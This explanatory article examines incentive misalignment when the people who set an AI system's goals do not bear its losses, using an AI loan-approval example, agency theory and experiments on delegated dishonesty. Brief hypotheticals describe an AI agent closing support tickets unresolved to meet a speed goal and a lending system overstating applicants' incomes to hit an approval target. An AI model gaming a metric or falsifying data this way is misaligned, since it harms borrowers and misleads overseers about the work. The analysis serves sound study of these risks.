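# Incentive misalignment in human-AI teams where goal-setters do not bear the consequences

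## Who sets the goal, who acts, who checks and who pays

Incentive misalignment in human-AI teams is a conflict of interest between the people who tell an AI system what to achieve and the people who suffer if the attempt goes badly. Economists studied the same conflict between managers and shareholders, and between insurers and their customers, long before AI systems could make decisions. It now arises with AI because companies let these systems make whole decisions, such as whom to lend to and at what price. Often, different people choose the target, check the output and live with the results. Work on the subject draws on economics, law and AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to.

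Suppose a bank manager whose bonus depends on the volume of lending decides that the bank's AI system should approve 70 per cent of personal-loan applications this quarter, up from 60. The system reads each application, estimates the chance of default and drafts an offer. A clerk looks at the offer and signs it off. Some months later, a number of borrowers cannot keep up the payments. The manager keeps her bonus whatever happens to the loans, but these borrowers lose their credit standing and perhaps the car they bought with the loan. If enough of them default, the bank may fail, and depositors then lose whatever deposit insurance does not cover.

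The manager in this example is the goal-setter, the person or organisation that decides what the AI system should aim for and how much risk is acceptable. The AI system is the executor, which carries out the goal. The clerk is the reviewer, who checks or approves what the system produces. The borrowers and depositors are the loss-bearers, the people who suffer when the outcome is bad.

### Joining and splitting the roles

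One person can hold nearly all of these roles. A private lender who lends her own savings, works out the terms on a spreadsheet and rereads each contract before signing it also bears the loss if a borrower defaults. But the borrower can be harmed too, by a loan he should never have had.

Commercial lending divides the work much more finely. Upstart, an American company whose AI models assess applicants for more than 100 banks and credit unions, stated in early 2026 that more than 90% of its loans were fully automated, with no human intervention by Upstart. The banks keep a say over the goal. According to the rating agency KBRA, they use Upstart's credit model to make loans under their own underwriting standards. Upstart's filing says that a bank may then keep the loan, or Upstart may buy it and immediately resell it to institutional investors. A bank that keeps the loan both sets the goal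 and bears the loss if the borrower defaults. Once investors own the loan, the bank no longer bears that loss, although the borrower, the model and the terms are the same. The bank still has a reason to lend carefully, because investors can refuse to buy from a careless lender, but its care then depends partly on what those investors can find out.

Humans keep signing off on figures that somebody has to explain to an outsider. Thomson Reuters reported in *Banks are using AI to review loans* that a loan officer or credit committee still signs off on how a bank accounts for the risk of unpaid loans, because regulators and auditors want to know how the bank reached the estimate.

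*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides the roles in a firm in a similar way. It splits a business decision into initiation (proposing something), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation, and monitoring (measuring performance and handing out rewards). Residual risk-bearing is a separate role, held by whoever takes what remains after the firm has met its fixed promises and therefore absorbs the shortfall in a bad year. Fama and Jensen hypothesised that organisations whose decision-makers bear little of the financial result survive partly because they keep the people who propose and carry out decisions apart from the people who approve and monitor them. Separating decision-making from risk-bearing is not a defect in itself, because combining them also has drawbacks. Where a few people do everything, as in a family firm, they also tend to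 hold most of the risk. The firm must then pick its decision-makers for their wealth as well as their skill, and owners with everything in one business pass up risky projects that would have lowered its costs.

The scheme only partly fits the bank. Fama and Jensen's risk-bearers accepted the risk by contract and collect the profit in good years, whereas a borrower gets no share of the bank's profit. Fama and Jensen's check also depends on the checker having some independence from the people managing the decision, but the clerk works for the manager who set the target.

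### Moral hazard, agency and externality

Moral hazard means taking more risk, or less care, because someone else bears part of the loss. The term comes from insurance, where a driver covered against theft may stop locking the car, and the insurer, which cannot watch every driver, pays for the extra thefts. Economists use the term because the driver bears only part of the total cost, without implying that the driver is wicked. The bank manager is in a similar position. Depositors cannot see the approval target, and a manager who takes a larger share of the gains than of the losses can profit from lending that loses money overall.

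Economists usually analyse moral hazard as a problem between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who does it and need not be an AI. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defined the relationship as a contract under which the principal engages someone to perform a service and gives them some authority to make decisions. If both parties look after their own interests, the agent will sometimes make decisions the principal would not have wanted. Jensen and Meckling defined the resulting cost as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct ("bonding"), and the "residual loss", which is the value still lost because the agent's decisions are not the best ones for the principal. The article opens with Adam Smith's complaint of 1776 that company directors, as managers "rather of other people's money than of their own",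 could not be expected to guard it as partners guard theirs.

In the standard principal-agent setup, the principal owns the outcome and worries about a careless agent. Recent work on AI mostly keeps this setup, with the AI system as the agent. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) describe a principal who reaps the reward and an agent who cuts corners because the principal cannot observe its effort. They worry, among other things, that an AI service will quietly pass a hard task to a cheap model. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) also treats the choice of model as the hidden action, and derives the payment a user should offer to change that choice.

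In the bank manager's case, by contrast, the danger comes from the person giving the instructions. She escapes much of the loss, and the executor may do exactly as she asks. Giving an AI agent wider powers affects two of the costs Jensen and Meckling count. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it lowers the cost of monitoring, because the principal reviews less, and raises the residual loss, because more actions can go wrong. A principal who bears both costs has a reason to balance them. The bank manager bears the cost of monitoring, through clerks' wages and slower approvals, but much of the residual loss falls on borrowers and depositors. Her cheapest arrangement therefore includes less review than someone who bore both costs would choose.

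A better contract with the executor does not help people outside the contract either. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen summarise an experiment by Saig and colleagues on paying an AI service by results. The service could route a task to any of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o), and the user could not see which. The best contract for inducing it to use GPT-4o, the strongest of them, paid $0.03 for a long answer without further inspection. Short answers were compared with a reference answer from a costlier model, and the contract paid $0.47 for those that did well. The expected benefit to the user was 14% higher than under the nearest simpler contract, which based payment on length alone. This figure covers only the user's benefit, by the user's own measure. If a bank manager wrote such a contract with approvals as the measure, she would get a system that put more effort into increasing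 approvals, but her borrowers would be no safer.

Agency theory also applies to the manager as an agent of the bank's owners, who can cut her pay or dismiss her. It is less useful for analysing effects on people who never hired her. The relevant idea there is the externality, an effect on people who neither agreed to it nor are compensated for it. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, count unfair discrimination in loan screening as an externality on the applicant. An applicant turned away by a faulty model has not accepted any of the risk, but a borrower who signs a loan on clear terms has accepted some of it, so not every default is an externality.

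Massachusetts made allegations of this kind against Earnest Operations, a student-loan company that used AI models to decide who qualified for a loan and on what terms. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for unequal effects on different groups. It also alleged that one input, the average default rate associated with an applicant's college, worked against Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI-Based Fair Lending Violations*, in the National Law Review, reports that regulators also alleged a lack of appropriate oversight of the models and of the company's procedures for overriding them. Earnest settled for $2.5 million and agreed to stop using the default rate, so these remain allegations.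 The alleged failure to test fits Korinek and Balwit's point that the operator of a system may have too little incentive to find out about harms that fall on others.

### What an AI executor changes

If a manager gave the same approval target to forty human loan officers, some would balk, because an officer who passes bad loans on instruction may lose her job, lose her savings in a lawsuit or, if it amounts to fraud, go to prison. An AI system has no career, wealth or liberty to lose.

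*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) develops this point for government, where officials who break the law can face prosecution or a claim for damages. An AI system in the same post would lack "fear of personal ex post liability", the fear of having to answer for its actions afterwards. The paper uses the term "AI henchman" for a system that serves its principal loyally and obeys the law only when breaking it would have bad consequences for the principal. A henchman would still avoid many violations to keep its principal out of trouble, but it would have little reason to avoid a bad outcome if the principal faced only minor consequences. And since nobody can sue or punish the system itself, there may be a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs and no one can fairly or practically be held to account.

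Human executors are also an imperfect safeguard because, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge, immunities and indemnities often protect officials from paying. They propose building AI agents that refuse illegal instructions even when the principal would gain. Such an agent should refuse an order to discriminate, but it would pursue a reckless approval target without objection if the target were lawful.

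Loan officers with different habits make different mistakes, which might partly cancel out. A target given to an AI system applies to thousands of applications at once, so an error in the target is repeated across them. But the same uniformity makes the system easier to examine. Korinek and Balwit observe that bias was harder to establish when individual loan officers made the decisions than it is with an algorithm.

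Finally, a goal-setter can give an AI system an objective and no other instructions. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* describes an arrangement in which the principal supplies an objective and receives the final output without seeing the reasoning in between. Korinek (2026), in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, places credit scoring at a stage where the AI recommends and a human approves, and argues that the economy is moving rapidly to a further stage, already familiar from algorithmic trading, where the human sets objectives and the AI decides. Upstart's automated loans suggest that much of consumer credit has already made that move. An objective alone leaves out a lot of what the goal-setter wants. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that is told to "resolve tickets quickly" and closes customers' requests without resolving them. A 70 per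 cent approval target is just as incomplete, because it doesn't require that the borrowers can repay.

### Direct and social alignment

The natural response to the ticket example is to build systems that understand what their users really want. This response tends to conflate two aims that Korinek and Balwit distinguish. A system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of the effect on anyone else. It has social alignment when its goals fit those of society at large, so that the interests of everyone it affects count.

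Direct alignment can fail when the operator works out what she wants, when she conveys it to the system, or when the system turns it into actions. In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, a developer wants a résumé-screening program free of racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data. The program's decisions are still biased because it uses names, addresses and colleges that correlate with race.

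In another example from Korinek and Balwit, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise the time people spend engaging with a social network, and the model also increases political polarisation. They give two versions of the example, with the same software and the same harm, that differ only in what Mark wants. In the first, he is dismayed by the polarisation. He specified his goal too narrowly, so direct alignment has failed. In the second, he learns of the polarisation and does not change course. The system has done what its operator wanted, so the failure is one of social alignment.

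The bank manager could be in the position of either Mark. If she wanted sound loans, but the system met her target by approving people who could not repay, better engineering would help both her and her borrowers. If she wanted the 70 per cent and did not much mind the defaults, the system needs no repair. Making it more obedient would serve her goal better without bringing that goal any closer to the borrowers' interests. It may make matters worse, because it removes the resistance that a reluctant loan officer used to offer. Korinek therefore recommends better engineering for direct alignment and better institutions for social alignment.

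Obedience would be enough in one case, where the operator was perfectly altruistic and weighed everyone else's welfare as heavily as her own. The goal she gave the system would then already include the borrowers' welfare. Korinek and Balwit do not count on finding such people, and add that an altruist who misjudged what others wanted would impose her own preferences on them.

Social alignment is also harder to define than direct alignment. People disagree about how freely banks should lend to applicants with poor credit records, because a strict rule keeps some applicants out of debt but denies others loans they would have repaid. Korinek and Balwit therefore require a system to respect only those rankings on which a society broadly agrees, such as the rejection of active discrimination against minorities. They also allow some negative externalities, provided the harm to outsiders is given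 its proper weight. At the bank, the manager weighs that harm, or fails to, when she picks the approval target.

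## Why a missing share of the loss changes the goal that is chosen

How much weight a manager gives to possible loan losses depends on her pay, her conscience and what she expects to happen to her if the loans fail. Pay is the easiest to model. The gain share, g, is the fraction of the total gain that reaches her, and the loss share, s, is the fraction of the total loss that falls on her. Both totals cover everybody, including borrowers and depositors. A manager whose bonus is 10% of the gain from new lending, and who pays nothing when loans fail, has g = 0.1 and s = 0. Even a manager who forfeits a year's bonus may have a very small s, because the total loss is so much larger than her bonus.

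### The gain-share and loss-share model

The goal-setter chooses a level of risk, x. For the bank manager, x could measure how far she loosens lending standards. B(x) is the total gain at that level, and D(x) is the expected loss, or the average over many repetitions. Suppose each further step adds less gain than the one before, because the bank takes the best remaining applicants first, and more expected loss, because later applicants default more often. B'(x) and D'(x) stand for the extra gain and extra expected loss from raising x slightly.

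The best level of risk for everyone combined is the x that maximizes B(x) − D(x), where B'(x) = D'(x). A little more risk adds more gain than loss below that level, while it adds more loss than gain above it. The goal-setter receives only g·B(x) and bears only s·D(x), so she raises x until g·B'(x) = s·D'(x), or B'(x)/D'(x) = s/g.

The ratio B'(x)/D'(x) falls as x rises, and it equals 1 at the level of x that is best for everyone. If s is smaller than g, the goal-setter raises x until the ratio is below 1, so she takes too much risk. If s is larger than g, she stops while the ratio is still above 1 and takes too little risk. If the two shares are equal, she picks the best level for everyone even if each share is only 1%, although with so little at stake she may not bother to work out what that level is.

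Suppose B(x) = 12x − x² and D(x) = x², both in millions of dollars. The solution to the goal-setter's condition is then x = 6g/(g + s). A gain share of 10% gives the following results.

| Loss share | Risk level she chooses | Total gain | Expected loss | Net value for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 5% | 4 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 10% | 3 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| 20% | 2 | 20 | 4 | 16 |

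A manager who bears no share of the losses keeps loosening standards as long as doing so adds to the gain, and by the time it stops adding, the losses have cancelled the entire gain. Executives who hold stock options are in a similar position. An option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, so it becomes more valuable as the share price rises above that level, but its value cannot fall below zero however far the share price drops. *Reining in excessive risk-taking by executives* (Lefebvre and Vieider, 2012) starts from the concern that such pay may lead executives to take more risk than is good for the company or its shareholders.

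The bottom row shows the opposite mismatch. An official who earns little credit when a new screening system works, and loses his job when it fails, will avoid risks worth taking. In this example, a loss share twice the gain share does as much damage as a loss share half the gain share.

### A careful goal and an aggressive goal

Goal-setters often choose between a few targets rather than from a continuous range. Suppose the manager can leave the approval rate at 60 per cent, which always yields 4, or raise it to 70 per cent, which yields 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 100 with probability 0.1. The higher target yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 on average, so the lower target is better by 5 for everyone taken together.

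With a gain share of 10%, the careful goal is worth 0.4 to the manager. The aggressive goal is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100s, or 0.9 − 10s, where s is her loss share. She prefers the aggressive goal when 0.9 − 10s is greater than 0.4, which is when her loss share is below 5%. For any gain share g, the threshold is g/2, so a manager who collected 20% of the gains would need a loss share of at least 10% to stay with the careful goal.

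If she bears none of the loss, switching to the aggressive goal gains her 0.5 and costs everyone else 5.5. If she bears between 5% and 10% of it, she still chooses the careful goal, even though she gives the loss too little weight. With two fixed targets, some mismatch therefore leaves her choice unchanged, whereas in the smooth version of the model any mismatch changes it.

The manager can also be too cautious if her share of the loss is above a threshold. If the possible loss is cut from 100 to 20, the aggressive goal averages 9 − 2 = 7, which beats a sure 4. She would still turn it down if her share of the loss, s, were above 25%, because her own average of 0.9 − 2s would then be less than the 0.4 she would get from the safe goal. A quarter of 20 is 5, so she would refuse the goal with the higher overall average if failing meant losing a job worth more than 5 to her.

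### Rare, late and widely spread losses

A board that judged the first pair of goals by their results would often prefer the wrong one. If each year's outcome is independent of the last, the aggressive goal has a 59% chance of running for five years without a loss and a 35% chance of running for ten. After five years without a loss, it has earned 50, against 20 for the careful goal. A rarer and larger loss makes the record more misleading. If the aggressive goal loses 1,090 with probability 0.01 and otherwise yields 10 as before, its average is still −1, but it now has a 90% chance of running for ten years without a loss.

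Delay reduces the manager's share of the loss if she may leave before the loss appears. Suppose her contract makes her bear 8% of any loss, but losses take three years to appear and there is an even chance that she will have left by then with nothing more to pay. Her expected share when she picks the target is then 4%, which is below the threshold. A clawback, which takes back pay already awarded if losses appear later, would restore part of the difference. Her wealth also limits her share, since she cannot pay more than she has.

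Losses spread across many people seldom come back to her either. If 50,000 borrowers share a loss of $100 million, each loses $2,000. Few would find it worth hiring a lawyer, and they may never learn that an approval target contributed to their loss.

Meanwhile, people start to copy those who have had good years. In *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* (Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer, 2024), almost 600 investors could either choose among lotteries themselves or copy the choice of one of five earlier participants. One of the five had a high rating for decision quality, took little risk and had earned £2.50. Another had a low quality rating, took a lot of risk and had earned £8.50. Some investors chose a participant with a low quality rating and high earnings, even though the instructions warned that earnings were a very noisy sign of skill. Far fewer chose high earners when they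 could also see the quality ratings. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by Apesteguia and colleagues, in which the participants who had taken the most risk topped the earnings rankings, largely by luck, and the people who copied them took more risk as a result. A manager with five lucky years behind her would benefit in the same way if her bank promoted people on their results.

### Experiments on risking other people's money

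The model assumes that the goal-setter cares only about her own money. Economists have tested how people gamble for strangers, but the experiments pay the decision-maker in different ways, and the model's prediction depends on how she is paid. Someone who gets a flat fee shares in neither the gain nor the loss, so under the model she has no reason to prefer one gamble to another. Someone who receives the same payoff as the other person should choose as she would for herself. The model predicts excessive risk only when the decision-maker's share of the gain exceeds her share of the loss.

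*Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2016) compared the first two schemes in a sample of 668 people from the Danish population. Decision-makers faced 40 choices between two coin-toss gambles, one safer than the other. Some chose for themselves, some for one other participant, and some for both. A fourth group made the same choices with no money at stake for anyone. When losses were impossible, all four groups made about 10.5 safe choices on average. When losses were possible, people choosing for themselves made 10.71 safe choices on average, compared with 9.85 for those choosing for someone else, 9.75 for those choosing for both and 9.27 for those with nothing at stake.

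The gap between choosing for oneself and choosing for another is thus less than one choice in forty, and a simple rank test does not rule out chance (p = 0.107). Andersson and colleagues found stronger evidence by fitting a statistical model to the choices. The model's parameter for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, was about 0.42 lower among people choosing for others. In one of the 40 choices, the extra loss aversion of people choosing for themselves led them to a gamble worth 36.2 kroner instead of one worth 39.2, a drop of 8%. The parameter was almost as low among people whose own money was at stake alongside the other person's, which the model does not predict.

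Füllbrunn and Luhan doubted that the result would survive a different statistical model, and in *Decision making for others: The case of Loss Aversion* they measured loss aversion more directly. Students in the Netherlands and Germany accepted or rejected six coin tosses, each with a prize of €6 and a possible loss of between €2 and €7. Dropping inconsistent answers left 125 participants. The median participant accepted a possible loss of up to €4 when choosing for themselves and up to €5 when choosing for a stranger. When the decision applied to both, the median was again €4. Füllbrunn and Luhan argue that earlier results conflicted because some studies put the decision-maker's own money at stake and others did not. That explains why Vieider and colleagues, who tested only the shared version, found no difference, but it doesn't explain the Danish result for shared stakes.

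Neither experiment shows people taking bad risks for others. A coin toss that wins €6 is favourable on average if the possible loss is €5, breaks even at €6 and is unfavourable at €7. The median participant choosing for a stranger therefore accepted every favourable bet and no others, while the median participant choosing for themselves turned down a favourable one. Erik Wengström, one of the economists behind the Danish experiment, concluded in a Lund University summary that letting someone else decide can raise expected returns.

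Loss aversion also lowers the threshold in the bank example. Füllbrunn and Luhan's median participant, with their own money at stake, weighed a loss about 1.5 times as heavily as a gain. A manager who did the same would choose the aggressive goal only if her loss share were below 3.3%, instead of 5%. A small loss share may therefore restrain people more than the basic model implies.

The closest test of the model uses lopsided pay. In *Risking Other People's Money*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2013) gave some decision-makers a hedged contract, which shielded their own pay from the risk they took for other people. They put other decision-makers in a tournament, where pay depended on doing better than a rival. Both schemes rewarded decision-makers for exposing other people to more risk, and they responded strongly, taking more risk for others than decision-makers without such incentives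 did. In the version published in 2020, Andersson and colleagues conclude that people respond to such pay "without much apparent concern for stakeholders", and that it hardly takes "financial psychopaths" for this to happen. Participants who were altruistic or had more social personality traits increased the risk less.

Work with finance professionals points to some restraint. In *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues (2019) recruited 408 Swedish professionals, along with 550 members of the public to act as clients. Each client made 25 investment decisions and could then replace them with an agent's. The agent was either a professional on a flat fee of 200 kronor, a professional who would earn exactly what the client earned, or an investment algorithm. Professionals choosing for clients had to aim at a set level of risk, from 1 (none) to 4 (the maximum return).

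In an experiment by Holzmeister and colleagues, only 16.9% of clients delegated to a professional on a flat fee, compared with 25.9% when the professional's pay matched their own and 37.9% when the agent was an algorithm. Those who delegated asked for an average risk level of 2.84, although they rated the risk in their own earlier choices at 2.58. Clients may therefore want some of the extra risk that agents take. The experiment provides only weak evidence about severe losses, because no client could end up with less than the initial 100 kronor.

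*You can't always get what you want* (Stefan, Holmén and colleagues, 2022) used the same experiment to study the professionals' own choices. As Freer and colleagues summarise that analysis, professionals generally took the requested risk level into account, but the portfolios they built for different levels overlapped considerably, so a client who asked for little risk could get much the same portfolio as one who asked for more. Holzmeister and colleagues cite several other experiments in which even strong financial incentives did little to stop agents from trying to follow their clients' preferences. These results are hard to explain if decision-makers are purely selfish. But a borrower whose loan depends on an approval target has usually had no chance to tell the manager how much risk is acceptable.

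### Why the results conflict

*Decision making for others involving risk* (Polman and Wu, 2020) and *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney) are reviews that pool this literature. They find that, on average, there is a very small difference or none between the risks people take for others and for themselves. The difference varies a good deal with the setting, and in medical decisions people accept less risk for others. An average near zero does not contradict the model, because most of these experiments test whether people treat other people's outcomes differently from their own. Few of them give the decision-maker a larger share of the gain than of the loss, as a manager's bonus does.

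Framing accounts for part of the variation. The Danish participants treated their own and other people's money alike until losses became possible. In *Responsibility effects in decision making under risk*, Pahlke, Strasser and Vieider (2015) studied people whose choices determined both their own payoff and someone else's. This responsibility made them more cautious when they had an even chance of a gain, but slightly more willing to gamble when they faced losses. Charness and Jackson also found that people were more cautious when deciding for a pair. DeAngelo, McCannon and Wyatt (2026) later repeated that experiment with language models in *The Role of Responsibility in AI's Strategic Risk-Taking*.

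Social distance also matters. *Are You Risk Averse Over Other People's Money?* (Chakravarty, Harrison and colleagues, 2005) found that people tended to be less risk-averse when deciding for an anonymous stranger. One explanation, which Lund University gives for the Danish results, is that loss aversion is partly an instinctive fear and that involving another person prompts more deliberate thinking. If so, a manager who sees only an approval rate should feel less of that fear than a loan officer who meets the borrower, though none of these experiments tested that comparison.

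Accountability can reduce both loss aversion and the extra risks people take with others' money. In *Risk-taking for others under accountability* (Pahlke, Strasser and Vieider, 2012), participants took risks for themselves and a passive recipient, and those who had to justify their choices were less loss-averse. In *Risk taking by agents* (Pollmann, Potters and Trautmann, 2014), people who answered to nobody took more risk for a principal than investors took for themselves, and accountability reduced the difference. The two findings are compatible if people who expect to explain themselves move towards whatever is easiest to defend. It is hard to defend refusing a favourable bet out of fear, or taking more risk with someone else's money than with one's own.

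Pollmann and colleagues also found that it mattered whether people had to answer for the decision or for its outcome. In the bank example, a manager who answers only for outcomes has nothing to explain in nine years out of ten, but one who has to justify the 70 per cent target when she sets it must say what would happen in the tenth year.

### Reputation and conscience

Reputation adds to the manager's loss share. Suppose she bears no part of the loss itself, but the bank will dismiss her if it occurs. If the job is worth R to her, the aggressive goal is worth 0.9 − 0.1R, and she chooses the careful goal only if R is greater than 5. Her bonus under the careful goal is 0.4 a year, so the job would have to be worth more than twelve years of bonuses. With the rarer loss of 1,090, the aggressive goal is worth 0.99 − 0.01R, and R would have to exceed 59, or nearly 150 years of bonuses. Fear of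 dismissal can therefore deter her from choosing a goal that fails fairly often, but it has almost no effect if the goal fails once in a century.

People who bear the losses can also apply pressure before anything goes wrong, if they know how the decision-maker is paid and can go elsewhere. Clients in the Swedish experiment did this by avoiding professionals on a flat fee. But depositors rarely know what a lending manager's bonus depends on.

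The model represents conscience as the weight the manager gives to other people's gains and losses. With no loss share, she gains 0.5 from the aggressive goal and everyone else loses 5.5, so she will reject it if she values a dollar of theirs at more than one-eleventh of a dollar of her own. That is a low threshold, and the evidence suggests that many people would meet it in some settings. The Swedish professionals investing for clients spent about 25 minutes on the 25 decisions when paid a flat fee that did not depend on the result, and about 26 with matched pay, compared with 21 for those investing for themselves. The task of hitting a set risk level may explain part of the difference. But the participants who raised other people's risk in return for hedged or tournament pay show that a suitable bonus can outweigh considerable concern for others.

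A person with a conscience can also avoid the decision by handing it to someone else. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people 'pass the buck'* describes experiments in which Mary Steffel and her collaborators found that people were two or three times as likely to hand over an unappealing choice when it was for someone else as when it was for themselves. In one experiment, participants had to pick a hotel from a poor selection. They delegated more often when booking for a boss who would know who had chosen than for one who would not. Even when the boss would never find out, they delegated more often than when booking for themselves, so fear of blame was not their only motive. They handed the choice only to people with the authority to take responsibility for it. They avoided passing it to junior colleagues because they expected that they would still be blamed themselves.

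## How setting a goal instead of a method makes misconduct easier to request

Suppose the bank manager wants more approvals than her applicants' finances justify. She could tell a loan officer to overstate their incomes, but she would have to ask explicitly, and the officer would remember it. With goal-based delegation, she gives an AI system an approval target and leaves the method to it, so she need not mention incomes at all. If the system overstates incomes to reach the target, she can tell the bank, and perhaps herself, that she only asked for more loans. The people in Steffel's experiments avoided an unpleasant decision by handing over all of it, whereas the manager can hand over only the unpleasant part and still set the target.

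*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) explains the attraction through moral cost, the discomfort of looking dishonest to oneself or to other people. This discomfort keeps many people from telling profitable lies. An open-ended instruction reduces it by letting the person who gives the instruction plausibly deny having intended the misconduct. Moral cost therefore depends on how a manager phrases her orders, unlike conscience in the gain-share model, which was a weight on other people's losses and stayed the same whatever the phrasing. Two managers with the same pay and the same concern for borrowers may behave differently because one has to write out a method and the other only sets a target.

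### Four ways to report a die roll

Köbis and colleagues tested the idea on 597 Americans recruited online. Each participant watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned 1 cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents and a report of ten sixes paid 60.

A control group of 152 people reported the rolls themselves. The rest had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways. A group of 142 wrote rules, entering the number the program should report for each face of the die. Another 150 picked one of three sets of training examples: one in which the reports matched the rolls, one in which every report was a six, and one in which some reports were too high. Each set showed ten rolls but only five reports, which left some doubt about what the program would learn. The last 153 set a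 seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", without seeing what any position would produce.

In the second study, with 801 participants, everyone outside the control group could choose to use the program or report the rolls themselves. The table gives the approximate share of people who were honest in each study, with 95% confidence intervals. For Study 2, the delegation rows cover only those who chose to delegate.

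| How people reported | What full cheating required | Honest | Study 1 interval | Study 2 interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By themselves | Reporting a six ten times | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Through written rules | Entering a six for every face | 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Through training examples | Choosing the set with only sixes | 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Through a goal dial | Choosing "maximize profit" | 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

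In Study 2, about half of participants delegated whichever interface they were offered (306 of 596 overall), although Köbis and colleagues had expected the vaguer interfaces to attract more people. This makes it less likely that the dial merely attracted people who already wanted to cheat, as does Study 1, where nobody could opt out of delegating and cheating rates were almost the same.

Deniability explains only part of the drop in honesty shown in the table. A rule-writer who enters a six next to a rolled one has spelled out the lie, yet honesty was still about 20 percentage points lower among rule-writers than in the control group. The researchers had not predicted this difference, which is about a quarter of the gap between self-reporting and the dial. Writing a lie down once may be easier than telling it again on every roll, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

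Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people turning it at random would have been "honest" about 14% of the time, close to the 15% observed. Choices were not random in a later experiment with the same labels, described below, where 31% of participants chose maximum profit and 11% chose accuracy. But a fifth chose the midpoint, and they are counted as cheating along with those who chose maximum profit.

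The size of the effect depends on the interface. When people in a later study wrote their instructions in ordinary sentences, only about a quarter asked for cheating, a share similar to that with written rules. The evidence for moral discomfort is indirect, since Köbis and colleagues asked participants afterwards about guilt and other feelings and found no pattern they could clearly interpret.

### When users know what the goal will do

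A person who turns a dial towards profit may not know how the program will make that profit. If this uncertainty makes people comfortable with the request, clearly explaining what the program will do should make them more honest. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025), in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, tested this prediction on 788 people, using the same game and a seven-point slider. Honest reporting earned a bonus of £0.35, and full cheating earned £0.60.

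The experiment had a two-by-two design. Half the participants saw a table of ten example rolls, with the numbers the program would report at whatever setting they tried and the total of each row. The other half saw only the slider. Independently of this, half had a slider that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", while the rest had one that ran from "maximize honesty" to "maximize cheating".

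Showing people the table made no detectable difference to where they set the slider, which ran from 1 (fully honest) to 7 (maximum over-reporting). The average setting was 4.28 with the table and 4.09 without it (p = 0.294). Changing the slider's label from profit to cheating reduced the average from 4.80 to 3.56 and the most common setting from 7 to 1. Even so, 20% of the people whose slider said "maximize cheating" set it to 7.

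Participants who had the table used it. They tried 7.5 settings on average before choosing one, compared with 2.8 for those without it, and they were better at predicting what the program would report. They understood what they were asking for and still asked for it. They seem to have been comfortable doing so more because the goal was called "profit" than because they didn't understand the mechanism. Most people approve of profit, but in this game the only way to raise it was to report false numbers.

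Participants may also have been responding to what they thought the researchers wanted. They could infer the researchers' view of cheating from a label that mentions it, whereas "maximize profit" in a paid online task can look like an invitation to cheat. Participants did rate a high setting as more permissible under the neutral labels, which fits either explanation. Ratings of guilt were low in every condition. Bonuses also changed less than the slider averages might suggest. The average fell from £0.51 to £0.46, which removed about a third of the unearned part.

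These findings matter for transparency law. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which Engelmann and colleagues cite, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This duty can help a deployer avoid doing harm by mistake, but it does little to restrain one who already understands the harm and profits from it. The experiment did not test disclosure to the people who bear the loss, or to a regulator who could act on it, and either might work differently.

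At the bank, the manager might then read a table of expected defaults beside the approval target and keep her target anyway. A blunter label, such as "approve people who cannot repay", might do more, but the company selling the software has little reason to write one. The label would also often be untrue, because a bank can raise approvals honestly by finding good applicants whom its old rules turned away. A real profit goal is therefore more ambiguous than the one in the die-roll game, where every extra penny came from a false report. That ambiguity gives a dishonest manager a better excuse, but it also means that most managers who set such a goal have asked for nothing wrong.

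These experiments also cannot show how large the effect would be in a business. Participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying in one case and 25 pence in the other. None of them risked a job or prosecution, and the loss fell on a research budget instead of a family with a loan. Higher stakes would increase both the temptation to lie and the moral discomfort of lying, and the data do not show which would grow faster. Köbis and colleagues point out that cheating in die-roll tasks predicts fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling, so the game does measure something about how people behave elsewhere. However, it does not measure collusion, because each participant acted alone.

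### Rent-setting software

Engelmann and colleagues observe that an ordinary Airbnb host would be unlikely to conspire with neighbours over prices, but might happily use an algorithm that has the same effect. American renters and governments have made a similar allegation about RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends apartment rents to landlords. According to ProPublica's *DOJ Files Antitrust Suit Against Maker of Rent-Setting Algorithm*, officials say the software covers more than three million apartments and uses data from over 16 million.

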